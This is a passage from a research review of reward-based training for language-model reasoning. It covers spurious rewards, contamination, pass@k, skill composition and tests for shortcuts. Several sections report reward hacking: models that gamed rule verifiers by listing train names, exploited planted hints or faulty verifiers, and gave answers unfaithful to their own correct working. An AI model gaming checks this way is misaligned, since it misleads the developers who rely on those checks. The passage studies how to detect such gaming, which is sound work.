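Washbourne and colleagues say they could usually trace a plateau to problems that were too easy, problems that were practically impossible within the response limit, or flaws that made a shortcut easier than reasoning. They give no counts, so this claim rests on their experience. They responded by filtering the training problems again between stages, using the latest model to find and remove those it had already mastered.

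They also stopped rewarding correct answers when the text was extremely repetitive. Their system compresses each rollout in chunks and sets the reward to zero if any chunk shrinks to less than 5% of its original size. This is one of the few rules in these reports that checks more than the final answer, but it catches only degenerate writing, so a shallow strategy written in normal prose would pass the check.

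### Random rewards that raise scores

Even a reward that carries no information can improve a model's score. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on mathematics problems and changed only the reward rule. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
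| The most common of the original model's 64 answers | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing; half of all rollouts, chosen at random | 21.4 |
| Any answer inside a box | 13.8 |

Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed flat or got worse under the random and wrong-answer rewards. Zhu and Kang found that some of the supposedly wrong answers they checked were correct, which weakens the wrong-answer result but not the random-reward result.

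Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to a habit the model already had. The model wrote Python code as part of its reasoning in 65% of its responses, and predicted the output itself because it could not run the code. These responses were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. With random rewards, the share containing code rose to as much as 95.6%. Problems on which the model switched from words to code accounted for 58.3% of the improvement, averaged over the different rewards.

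Making Qwen begin each response with a sentence proposing to use Python induced the habit of writing code without any training, and raised its accuracy by 15.0 points. The same sentence lowered the score of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct by 21.6 points. Writing code is not obviously a shallow strategy for Qwen, because it still worked when the numbers in a problem changed. However, Qwen stopped writing code when the same problem was presented with a different story.

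It is less obvious why random rewards would favour code, since they give every behaviour an average advantage of zero. Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping. With ε = 0.2, clipping stops downward pushes on a token with a probability of 0.85 at 0.68, but it never stops upward pushes because the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach. For a token with a probability of 0.02, the limits are 0.016 and 0.024, which restrain both directions equally. Random updates therefore tend to make likely tokens likelier, which reinforces the model's existing habits. When the team removed clipping, using three different methods, the score rose or fell depending on the random seed instead of reliably improving.

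### How much was test contamination?

Another possible explanation is the contamination that already cast doubt on Qwen's MATH-500 gains. *Reasoning or Memorization?* measured it by showing models only the first 60% of each question. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the questions and answered 53.6% correctly. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, Qwen completed none of the questions and answered 2.0% correctly.

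The team then generated new arithmetic problems with five or ten steps, which Qwen could not have seen. Correct rewards steadily improved the model. Random rewards brought at most small, unstable gains, and rewarding every answer except the correct one quickly ruined its performance.

The arithmetic test is an imperfect comparison. The model almost never got the long decimal answers exactly right, so the correct reward had to be based on how close each answer was. The model may also have no dormant habit, such as writing code, that random rewards could bring out on long arithmetic. Random rewards would then fail on this test even if contamination had played no part in the MATH-500 result.

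Results on the AIME competition are easier to compare because the two years' tests are similar. When given 60% of a question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 20% of the 2024 questions and none of the 2025 ones. Shao and colleagues found that the random, wrong-answer and format rewards raised the model's 2024 score by about 10 points. On the 2025 test, rewards other than the correct-answer reward changed its score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. These figures are noisy because each test has only 30 questions, but the pattern is what contamination would produce.

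The untrained model scored much better on MATH-500 when researchers gave it the question alone, without the standard chat template. Much of the apparent improvement from training brought the model back to that level, so this part of the gain didn't come from better mathematics or from memory.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* later looked for signs of recall inside the model. It measured perplexity, which is high when a model assigns a text low probability. As Qwen was trained with rewards for wrong answers, the perplexity of MATH-500 answers fell, while that of the full text, including the questions, rose. In Llama and OLMo, both rose. Adjusting particular neurons in the middle layers could strengthen or weaken the effect. However, the paper chose as its examples of leaked questions those that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards, which assumes part of the conclusion.

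Contamination is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) report gains from random rewards in Llama as well as in two Alibaba models, Qwen-Math and QwQ. They also dispute the clipping explanation. They calculate that clipping makes a model's output more predictable but provides no useful learning signal of its own, and more predictable output does not guarantee better answers. They discuss earlier experiments by other researchers in which random rewards brought no consistent benefit and sometimes did harm. Researchers still disagree about when random rewards help.

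All of these explanations depend on the model already having something useful, such as a good habit, a remembered answer or a format it can recover. A model with little domain knowledge has less to bring out, which Shao and colleagues suggest is why smaller models benefited less from random rewards. In the 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards*, they advise other researchers to train a second copy of the model on meaningless rewards as a control. In that comparison, correct rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 29.1 points, only 7.7 more than random rewards did.

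## Can reward-based training supply what pre-training left out?

Even random rewards can bring out habits that a model already has, so correct rewards may do much the same thing more efficiently. The argument that reward-based training cannot go further has three steps:

1. An update reinforces only text that the model has sampled.
2. A base model does not sample solutions that need knowledge it lacks.
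3. Training can therefore only make the base model's existing solutions more frequent.

This is the amplification argument. Its first step holds because each GRPO update acts on the rollouts in the current batch. The second step is almost true by definition for an isolated fact, such as a foreign word the model has never seen, but it is less obvious for a solution whose steps are all familiar. The conclusion also depends on every rollout coming from the base model, but after the first update they come from a changed model, which may write things the base model practically never would.

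### Base models that overtake their trained versions

The best-known evidence for the argument comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which compares base models with their RLVR-trained versions at large k, meaning many attempts at each problem. If training teaches a model to solve new problems, the trained version should still be ahead when both have hundreds of attempts. The main tests used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B on six sets of mathematics problems. Further tests used other models on programming and visual reasoning.

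The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when each had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about nine percentage points with 128 attempts per problem. In a separate run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell.

Training makes a model's output less varied, which could lower pass@k by itself. Yue and colleagues therefore raised the trained model's sampling temperature, a setting that controls randomness, until its output was as varied as the base model's. The trained model still fell behind at large k. Training with 32 rollouts per problem instead of eight helped slightly, but the base model still overtook the trained one. They leave open whether much longer training would prevent this.

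On AIME 2024, the base model could also solve nearly every problem that the trained model solved. A second test measured the perplexity, under the base model, of 16 of the trained model's responses to each of two AIME problems. These responses were about as predictable under the base model as the more typical of its own, which suggests that it could have written them.

The perplexity test is weak evidence because it used only two problems and because perplexity averages over all the tokens in a response, so it can stay low even when one decisive step is very unlikely. If the base model gives one token in a 500-token solution a probability of one in a million, the perplexity rises by less than 3%, but the model will almost never write that solution.

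By contrast, a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning scored clearly above the base model at every k. This fits the amplification argument, since the imitated text came from outside the model.

### When guessing inflates pass@k

Pass@k counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts ends in the right answer, regardless of the reasoning, so a model can pass by guessing if it gets enough attempts. The table shows how often a model that guesses at random would appear to solve a multiple-choice question with five options, or an AIME problem, whose answer is always a whole number from 0 to 999.

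| Attempts | Five options | AIME answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.1% |
| 16 | 97% | 1.6% |
| 128 | 100% | 12% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 64% |

Real guesses are usually better than random, because a model can often tell that an answer should be a small number or an even one. Guessing also favours the base model in this comparison, because a model that scatters its guesses over many answers will eventually hit the right one, unlike a model that has settled on one wrong answer. The base model could therefore overtake its trained version without being able to solve any additional problems.

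Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses in two ways. They tested the models on programming, where a random guess has almost no chance of passing a full set of tests, and the crossover appeared there too. They also read each model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved, those with a success rate below 5%. On GSM8K, the base model had written at least one valid solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the figures were five of six and four of six, leaving out one unclear case.

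These samples are small, especially for AIME, where guessing matters most at large k. But together with the programming results, they make it unlikely that guessing explains the whole crossover.

### Learning from failed attempts

A model's pass@256 can fall even when it has learned to solve new problems, if it has lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) makes this point and attributes the losses to how training allocates its updates.

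Suppose a model solves a problem in one of eight rollouts. If its true success rate is 1/8, the chance that it fails 256 times in a row is (7/8)²⁵⁶, or about one in 700 trillion, so more training on that problem can't noticeably raise its pass@256. The training can still narrow the model's output, and the model may lose rare solutions to other problems as a result.

The team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 MATH problems for 20 epochs, with eight rollouts per problem in each epoch. Between epochs 5 and 20, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

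They then updated the model only on problems where all eight rollouts had failed. The model would learn nothing from such groups under GRPO, so they used a rule that counts each wrong answer as −1 even when the whole group is wrong. Every update therefore made wrong answers the model had written less likely. Pass@256 rose above the base model's on both benchmarks. Training only on problems with more successes tended to lower pass@256, with larger declines for problems the model solved more often.

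This result weakens the first step of the amplification argument. Penalizing wrong answers shifts probability to other answers, which can include correct solutions that the model has never sampled. But the penalty doesn't favor any particular solution, so it helps only if a correct one is already among the likelier alternatives. On the star graphs, the model had no such alternative, and penalizing its failures led to meaningless repetition.

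The base model could probably solve many of the problems in this experiment. Chen and colleagues point out that a model with a pass@256 of 99% on a problem will fail eight times in a row 87% of the time. The gain may therefore come mostly from making rare solutions more common.

They also followed individual problems from three benchmarks not used in training through an ordinary training run. The base model had failed all 256 attempts at 265 of these problems and had solved the other 711 at least once. The table's last two columns count correct answers in 256 attempts, after training for the newly solved problems and before training for the lost ones.

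| Change from the base model | Problems | Two or more correct | Five or more correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly solved after 2 passes | 70 | 27 | 3 |
| Newly solved after 20 passes | 38 | 17 | 3 |
| Lost after 20 passes | 152 | 91 | 32 |

Some of these changes would occur without any training. A model with a 0.2% success rate on a problem has a 60% chance of failing 256 times in a row, and then a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 256 attempts. If the success rate has not changed and the two tests produce five correct answers in total, there is only about a 3% chance that all five came from the second test. Only three of the newly solved problems had at least five correct answers at either checkpoint, so the evidence that ordinary training made new problems solvable is weak, and weaker than the evidence of loss.

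The team's own method gives most weight to problems with few or no successes and skips those that the model solves in at least half of its rollouts. It was the only method tested whose pass@256 matched or exceeded the base model's on all four benchmarks. The difference was at most 0.4 points on three of them, but on AIME 2025 pass@256 rose from 53.3% to 63.3%, or three more problems out of 30. The method seems to have preserved the range of problems the base model could solve more than it extended it, though the evidence comes from one 7-billion-parameter model with a single run per method.

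### Building new solutions from known skills

The second step of the amplification argument is about solutions that need knowledge the model lacks. Most of the evidence for new abilities comes from problems where the model already had all the required knowledge but had never combined it.

In the string-function experiments by Yuan and colleagues, reinforcement learning taught a model to combine functions that it had learned one at a time. The skill carried over to a different task on which the model had never practised combining anything, as long as it had already learned that task's basic skills. Next-token prediction on the same data produced neither result, so the data alone can't account for them. The trained model's lead could shrink at large k on easy problems, but it grew sharply on difficult ones, which also contrasts with the crossover that Yue and colleagues observed.

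*RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* reports a similar result with fully known pre-training data. A model first learned simple rules for replacing symbols, then received a reward only for reaching the right final string. It learned to solve new problems that the pre-trained model rarely solved even with far more attempts. Fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers helped at first, but the gains levelled off.

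With ordinary mathematics problems, the evidence is harder to interpret. *Composition-RL* (2026) joins two problems so that the answer to the first becomes a number in the second. Compared with training on the original problems, training on these pairs raised accuracy on chains of three problems from 40% to 69% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 58% to 78% for a 30-billion-parameter one. These figures average single attempts, so they don't show whether the base model was unable to solve the longer chains or could solve them only some of the time.

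A longer problem may require more of the same steps without requiring a new way to arrange them. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) separates length from arrangement by representing each Countdown solution as a tree. The tree for (a + b) × (c − d) is balanced, while the tree for a − (b × (c + d)) has most of its operations on the right. After reinforcement learning, the model could handle more numbers than it had trained on, as well as tree shapes it had not seen. It learned the balanced shapes first and remained unreliable on those weighted to the right. One possible reason is that a model writing from left to right has to commit to the first number before it has worked out the rest.

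Other experiments found little or no ability to combine skills. In *OMEGA*, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings on problems that called for a new strategy. The models that failed to combine two mathematical skills had practised each skill only separately, so they had never earned a reward for combining them. A finding in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* may explain their failure. Training on combined tasks also improved the individual skills, but training on individual skills was not always enough for the combined tasks.

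Practising combinations is not always sufficient either. The models that Krishnamurthy and colleagues trained practised on chains but made no progress without earlier examples of short ones, probably because, as with Qu's string operations, they almost never completed a chain by themselves. The length of the run may matter too. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports that on some families of programming problems, a model can go a long time without visible progress and then learn suddenly, so a short run could miss an ability that a longer one would produce.

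Training can take a model far beyond what the base model does in practice. Suppose a problem requires joining familiar steps correctly three times, and the model gets each join right 1% of the time. It will solve the problem about once in a million attempts. If training on shorter problems raises its success on each join to 90%, it will solve the problem about 73% of the time.

Strictly speaking, this training only made an existing solution more frequent. But a language model normally gives every possible text some probability, so in that sense no training could do anything else. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that if k, the number of attempts, is astronomically large, even random tokens would eventually form a correct solution. The amplification argument is therefore testable only if "existing" means that the base model produces the solution within some realistic number of attempts. Its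 defenders and critics can agree on every result and still disagree about what that number should be.

### A curriculum with a few worked solutions

Another method for expanding what models can solve combines reward with outside help. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* applied it to five Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In each of three rounds, the researchers had the model attempt every training problem 256 times to find those it rarely or never solved. A stronger model wrote solutions to 20 to 43 of these. The researchers trained the weaker model on the solutions with SFT, then used GRPO on problems chosen to suit its new level.

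Curriculum training raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, across five models and three benchmarks. Ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. The base models failed all 256 attempts at a test problem in 538 cases, and the curriculum-trained versions solved 226 of these. After training, 350 cases were unsolved in total, so the trained models must have failed 38 that the base models could solve.

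The individual counts are not fully reliable. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the benchmark scores imply that the base model left 53 problems unsolved, but the reported count is 86. Before training, the DeepSeek model solved only 15.2% of MATH-500 problems on a single attempt, which is surprisingly low for a model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1. A short response limit or a strict answer format may have caused some of its failures. If so, part of what the training did was fix those failures.

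Each model saw only 60 to 103 written solutions over the three rounds, but these came from outside the model, so the result does not contradict the amplification argument. No model received the same solutions without GRPO, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from reward. The result does suggest that a little imitation at the edge of a model's ability can give it much more to learn from during reinforcement learning.

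### How much pre-training is enough?

If missing knowledge causes the plateau, adding that knowledge before reinforcement learning should raise it. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained small models from scratch on 10 billion tokens of artificial word problems to control exactly what the models knew beforehand.

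Each problem is a network of arithmetic relations presented as a story, for example about animals in a zoo or schools in a city. The number of operations sets the difficulty. An attempt counts as correct only if a program verifies every intermediate step and the final answer, so lucky guesses cannot inflate pass@k.

In the first experiment, pre-training covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. On these problems, reinforcement learning improved pass@1 but not pass@128, much as Yue and colleagues had found with real mathematics. On longer problems, it raised pass@128 by up to 42 points if the model had practised on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could occasionally solve. Practice on problems with 17 to 20 operations helped little because the model almost never earned a reward.

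The researchers next kept the reinforcement learning the same and varied the share of pre-training problems that came from the harder end of the range. When these problems made up 20% of the data, reinforcement learning raised pass@128 on problems with 15 to 20 operations by more than 22 points, the largest improvement of any mixture. The training reward rose little when the data included hardly any of them. When their share was above 20%, the base model was already better and reinforcement learning added less.

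Another experiment comes closer to testing missing knowledge. In pre-training, the models learned to solve zoo problems of every length, but the only school problems they saw, if any, were the simplest ones, with two operations each. Half of the problems in reinforcement learning were then about schools. When school problems made up 0% or 0.1% of the pre-training data, the models failed to learn to solve longer school problems. At 1%, they learned to solve school problems with as many as 20 operations.

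The 1% exposure that Zhang and colleagues describe as sparse is 100 million tokens out of 10 billion, which is a lot of text about two-step sums. The threshold also depends on what the text contains. In a companion experiment, 0.1% was enough for substantial transfer when the school problems covered every length.

They also compared reinforcement learning with mid-training using equal amounts of compute. Generating rollouts and learning from them takes a lot of compute. They estimated that 100 steps of reinforcement learning with 1,024 problems per step use as much as mid-training on 2.1 billion tokens. Splitting the compute between the two methods scored 10.8 points higher on the hardest problems than reinforcement learning alone. However, when the total compute was equivalent to mid-training on 8.4 billion tokens or more, reinforcement learning alone gave the best pass@128 on those problems.

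The models had only 100 million parameters, and all the problems used the same kind of arithmetic. The 1% threshold is therefore unlikely to apply in medicine or law, where each case may depend on different facts.

### Choosing the text

Experiments with larger models and ordinary text also suggest that early training affects how much reinforcement learning can add. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, about a fifth of them mathematical, and applied GRPO to versions saved along the way. GRPO raised the GSM8K accuracy of the version saved after only 4 billion tokens from about 2% to 18%.

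If the text was evenly mixed, even this early version had seen about 800 million tokens of mathematics. Reinforcement learning was also unreliable at this stage. With some random seeds, models saved between 4 and 10 billion tokens into pre-training failed to improve, and the published averages exclude those runs.

Reinforcement learning added less on the harder MATH problems, so the team tried two remedies. They trained a model with 4 billion parameters on the same text, and they trained the smaller model on an extra 10 billion tokens rich in mathematics and reasoning. The larger model scored higher both before and after reinforcement learning, but its gain was no larger than the smaller model's. The extra text substantially increased the smaller model's gain from reinforcement learning.

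That comparison favours choosing better text over building a bigger model, at least at this scale. But the second remedy also increased the total amount of text by a fifth, so the comparison doesn't completely separate the effect of the kind of text from that of the amount. Bansal and colleagues also found that a model's pass@k before reinforcement learning was a good predictor of its pass@k afterwards.

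They also conclude that earlier SFT causes the narrowing behind the crossover at large k. When they applied reinforcement learning directly to a saved model, both pass@1 and pass@32 rose. When they first used SFT on the same questions, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. SFT can't be the whole explanation, because the main mathematics runs examined by Yue and colleagues started from base models without a separate SFT stage. The crossovers in those runs sometimes appeared only after hundreds of attempts, so a test that stops at 32 could miss them.

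In *OctoThinker*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked whether training on different text could help a model that responded badly to reinforcement learning. They gave Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B the same GRPO training on about 8,000 mathematics problems. Qwen improved steadily. Llama typically put an answer in a box first, then repeated itself until it reached the 4,096-token limit. Its scores hardly rose, and on GSM8K they fell.

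The team then mid-trained copies of Llama on 20 billion tokens from different collections of mathematical web pages. The copies had fairly similar scores before reinforcement learning. Afterwards, those trained on the MegaMath-Web-Pro collections had improved a lot, while the one trained on FineMath-4plus had improved only slightly and had the same trouble with repetition. Adding long worked solutions to the mixture raised scores further but made training unstable, with sudden drops in accuracy.

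Wang and colleagues note that the benefits of more mid-training often do not show up in a base model's ordinary test scores. Standard accuracy can miss solutions that a model produces only once in many attempts, and reinforcement learning depends on these solutions. Their observation is compatible with the finding that performance before reinforcement learning predicts performance afterwards, because the two rely on different measures.

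For their final models, they mid-trained Llama on 200 billion tokens and then on another 20 billion that included worked solutions. After reinforcement learning, these models did about as well as Qwen2.5 models of the same size, so Llama's design didn't prevent it from learning. The new text probably taught it good reasoning habits as well as mathematics, and the two-by-two test on Llama suggests that both the mathematics and the reasoning examples mattered. Some of the improvement may also have come from a 70-billion-parameter Llama, which had rewritten one of the collections.

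These experiments support the claim that training on the right text before reinforcement learning can turn a run that hardly improves into one that improves a lot, but none shows that the plateau disappears. A model that catches up with Qwen still plateaus, only at a higher level. QUEEN came close to grandmaster level after gaining access to expert chess knowledge, but it improved through imitation instead of GRPO.

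### Three achievements that the dispute runs together

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three achievements as one. The evidence of new ability is strongest for combining known skills. That evidence comes mainly from artificial tasks, but there the researchers knew what the model had already learned and could rule out memorised solutions. The failures mostly involve models that never practised combinations or never completed one. Qu would call these models composition-limited.

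When the base model already solves a problem occasionally, training can make those successes common without needing to teach it anything new. Ordinary RLVR clearly does this, but in the runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model lost the ability to solve about four times as many problems as it gained. Concentrating training on the hardest problems seems to reduce these losses.

The amplification argument is best supported when it comes to acquiring facts. In the closest test, which used school stories, reinforcement learning failed when pre-training had included no such stories. None of the positive results above shows a model learning a missing fact from right-or-wrong rewards alone.

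Reward-based training can in principle supply a missing fact, because a model can sometimes guess the fact and have the reward confirm it. Suppose a model must name a person's birthday and picks one of 366 dates at random. A group of eight rollouts has about a 2% chance of containing the right date, so the model would need about 46 groups on average to find it. GRPO could then reinforce it. But knowing one person's birthday doesn't help with the next, so the model would have to repeat the search for every person, while a single sentence of ordinary text could state the date. A skill such as joining two steps is worth a long search because the model can use it in thousands of other problems.

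Reward-based training can draw on new information when the model interacts with something that returns it. If the model can search the web, a rollout may include a fact that was never in its training data, and the update can reinforce an answer that uses that fact. In a game, the model observes what follows from each move under the rules and against an opponent, which is how AlphaZero could learn from random parameters. This weakens the first step of the amplification argument, because the rollout no longer consists only of what the model could have written unaided. Yue and colleagues suggest that the lack of such interaction may explain the limits they observed.

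A model trained with a search engine may learn only to look facts up, not to remember them. Testing it without the search engine would show which it had learned.

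## Tests that separate reasoning from surface patterns

In most tests of reasoning, the tester changes something that shouldn't matter, or removes something the model shouldn't need, and checks whether the model still succeeds.

The vague phrase "genuine reasoning" has two testable meanings. One is that a model still succeeds when a problem is changed in ways that leave its logic intact, which *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) treats as a critical attribute of robust reasoning. The other is that the model's answer depends partly on its written steps, so changing the steps changes the answer.

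Using a sound method and relying on written working are separate properties, and a model can have either without the other. Suppose two models are asked how many eggs fill 25 boxes of 48. The first has learned a sound method that it carries out internally, and its written working doesn't affect its answer. It still gets 1,200 when the problem is about bricks or when someone inserts a false step into its working. The second writes "multiply the first number by the last number" and does exactly that. Changing its working changes its answer, but so does adding the date to the end of the question, because the last number is then part of the date.

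### Renaming the objects in a problem

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) tested for the first property with puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes some trains and their cars, and states whether each train goes east or west. The model has to write a general rule that explains the directions, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car."

A common way to check such a rule is to apply it to the listed trains. A model can pass this check by writing "train0 goes east" and so on for each eastbound train, without finding any pattern. Helff and colleagues call their remedy isomorphic perturbation testing:

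1. The model writes one rule for the original puzzle.
2. A program checks the rule against the original trains.
3. The program gives every train and car a new name but keeps colours, lengths and other properties the same.
4. It checks the same rule against the renamed trains.

A rule about red cars passes both checks, while a list of names passes only the original one and so counts as a shortcut. Some shortcuts looked like rules. For example, GPT-5 once wrote that a train goes east if it contains one of several named cars, and those cars belonged to the eastbound trains.

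The benchmark has 1,000 puzzles in four levels of difficulty. The table shows a selection of the models.

| Model | Hardest 250 puzzles solved after renaming | Shortcuts in all 1,000 puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 44% | 83 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 32 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 368 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2% | 13 |
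| OLMo-3 32B | 2% | 0 |
| Ministral-3 14B | 7% | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0 |

GPT-5 nano took shortcuts on 184 of the 250 hardest puzzles, so the ordinary check would have counted about 77% of them as solved instead of 3%.

Helff and colleagues found shortcuts only in models trained with RLVR, but several facts weaken this comparison. They had to assume how OpenAI trained its models. OLMo-3 32B was trained with RLVR and took no shortcuts, although OLMo-3.1, which received more of it, took 13. The Ministral models, which had no RLVR, wrote rules with valid syntax only about half the time, so they had fewer chances to pass any check.

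A training experiment provides better evidence of cause. The team trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on these puzzles for about 500 steps. One copy earned its reward from the ordinary check and the other from the check with renamed trains. In the run with the ordinary check, the scores on both checks rose together until about step 250. The ordinary score then kept climbing while the renamed score levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. In the other run, the gap stayed near zero. The runs differed only in which check gave the reward, so the ordinary check probably caused the shortcuts, though this is a single pair of runs on one kind of puzzle.

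Renaming can miss a shortcut that doesn't depend on names. If all the eastbound trains have three cars, a rule about three cars passes both checks even if the puzzle's author intended a rule about red cars.

Other tests make the model solve the altered problem from scratch. This introduces the opposite error, where a model that reasons well can appear to fail because the change made the problem harder or altered its answer. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) guards against this by accepting a reworded problem only if it keeps the original numbers and correct answer and passes a validity check. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) instead builds logic problems without surface clues from the start. It names properties with random strings and reassigns object names in every problem. To make a statement unprovable, it corrupts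 a randomly chosen premise, so the premise's position doesn't reveal the answer.

If neither side in a chess game can still castle, a tester can reflect the position from left to right, and every legal move will have a mirror image. A model that finds the best move only in the original position is relying on something other than the rules, although the reflected position may also look less like the ones it trained on.

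Chance can also make a model look fragile. Suppose it solves 70 of 100 original problems and 62 of the altered versions, failing 14 it had solved and solving 6 it had failed. If altering the problems had no effect, a split at least as uneven as 14 to 6 would occur about 12% of the time. The tester needs more problems, or several attempts at each, before drawing a conclusion.

### KinGPT: a small baseline for chess puzzles

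A model may solve a new problem because the problem resembles many it saw in training. A researcher can find out how much of a benchmark can be solved this way by training a small model that does little besides match inputs to answers. In *Generalization or Memorization?*, Tang (2026) did this for chess.

KinGPT has 25 million parameters, less than a hundredth as many as the models it competed against. It reads a position one character at a time and outputs a move without written reasoning. The best version was trained on 13.4 million positions paired with their best moves, nearly all from Lichess puzzles. Tang removed the test positions from the puzzle data.

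On 600 positions from puzzles with checkmate in one, two or three moves, KinGPT found a correct move 84.6% of the time. ChessGPT, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on chess games and writing about chess, found one 27.9% of the time with one attempt and 58.7% with ten. Across 20 common puzzle themes, KinGPT chose the right first move 70.3% of the time, compared with 53.6% for C1-4B, the 4-billion-parameter model that Tang, Wen and colleagues trained to explain its moves.

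The comparison with C1-4B is inexact. C1-4B's test puzzles were unpublished, so Tang drew new ones with the same themes. Tang also accepted alternative moves that led to an equally fast checkmate, which may have helped KinGPT. The gap is too large for sampling noise to explain.

When a baseline that relies on resemblance to training problems matches a larger model, a high score on the benchmark is not evidence of reasoning. If the larger model scores higher, especially on problems unlike those in training, resemblance is a less likely explanation for its success.

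KinGPT's strong baseline score shows that a model can solve these puzzles without writing any reasoning, but it doesn't show how C1-4B solves them or prove that KinGPT only matches patterns. KinGPT named a legal move in 99.5% of positions without a list to choose from, so it may have learned a good deal about how the pieces move.

Another version of KinGPT was trained only on positions from games between chess engines. It found the right move in 2.2% of the test positions and a legal one in 28.3%. This could mean KinGPT's skill is limited to positions like those it has seen, but this version also had only about 1/240 as many training positions.

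### Removing a hint and tracking commitment

A model can also earn rewards from a clue that the developer overlooked. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, planted such clues on purpose in mathematics and code problems. They used three settings:

- The prompt stated that a Stanford professor believed the answer was a certain value, which was the correct one.
- The model trained on problems that contained the answer without saying so. In mathematics, the answer appeared as the problem's index number.
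- The model trained with a faulty verifier. In mathematics, it accepted any answer divisible by five as well as the correct one.

In this test, a response counts as a shortcut if it passes only because of the clue. If the clue is a hint in the prompt, the model is right with the hint and wrong without it. If the verifier is faulty, the answer passes that verifier but fails a sound one.

In one example, each of 93 students takes mathematics, a foreign language or both. Since 70 take mathematics and 54 take a language, 39 take only mathematics. The model had been trained on problems that contained hidden answers, but this one had none. It correctly worked out 39 and repeated it several times, then answered 28, explaining that this fitted "typical problem constraints and options," so its sound written steps did not determine its answer.

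Zhang and colleagues also looked for shortcuts without removing anything. Their method cuts the reasoning off after each step, forces the model to answer, and measures how concentrated its probabilities are at the first token of the answer:

C = Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of token i. If one token has a probability of 97% and three others have 1% each, C is about −0.17. If four tokens are equally likely, C is about −1.39. A value near zero means the model gives almost all the probability to one way of beginning its answer. The method plots C against progress through the reasoning and uses the area under the curve as its score, so a model scores high if C gets close to zero early.

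Shortcut responses tended to show this early commitment. On mathematics problems with Qwen2.5-3B, the detector's F1 score ranged from 0.73 to 0.91 across the three settings. F1 combines missed shortcuts and false alarms into one number, with a maximum of 1. GPT-4o, judging the written responses, scored between 0.60 and 0.64. The detector scored lower on code, from 0.63 to 0.80.

*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) introduced an earlier, related method, which cuts the reasoning off at several points and measures how early the partial reasoning is enough to earn the reward. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, this method was about as accurate on mathematics but took roughly 11 times as long, because it samples several answers at every cut.

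Early commitment can also be harmless. A model that has learned 7 × 8 will commit to 56 before writing anything, so the detector is most useful on problems too hard for the model to answer without intermediate steps.

Removing the hint can mislead too. A model that ignores the hint and solves a problem half the time has a 25% chance of being right with the hint and wrong without it. Several attempts under each condition reduce this error. The test will also count a response as faithful when the model copied the hint on a problem it could have solved anyway.

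### Interfering with silent thoughts

A tester can alter a model's reasoning partway through to see whether the answer depends on it. *The Weight of Silence* did this with a chess model whose reasoning is partly silent. An ordinary model reasons by picking a word at each step and using it as the next input. In its silent steps, this model instead uses its internal state, a long list of numbers, as the next input.

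The model was a 14-billion-parameter Qwen, fine-tuned on 12,002 positions paired with explanations. Further fine-tuning replaced the first parts of each explanation with four silent thoughts, and GRPO training followed. The study interfered with the thoughts in five ways, before and after GRPO. The table shows how often the model then named a legal move.

| What the four thoughts contained | Before GRPO, 100 positions | After GRPO, 100 positions | After GRPO, 1,000 positions |
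|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own thoughts | 48% | 58% | 56.7% |
| One average thought, the same for every board | 48% | 58% | 56.5% |
| Random numbers of similar size | 48% | 60% | 55.5% |
| Nothing; thoughts removed | 44% | 57% | 54.7% |
| Padding tokens, which the model normally ignores | 39% | 53% | 46.1% |
| Zeros | 1% | 9% | 11.3% |

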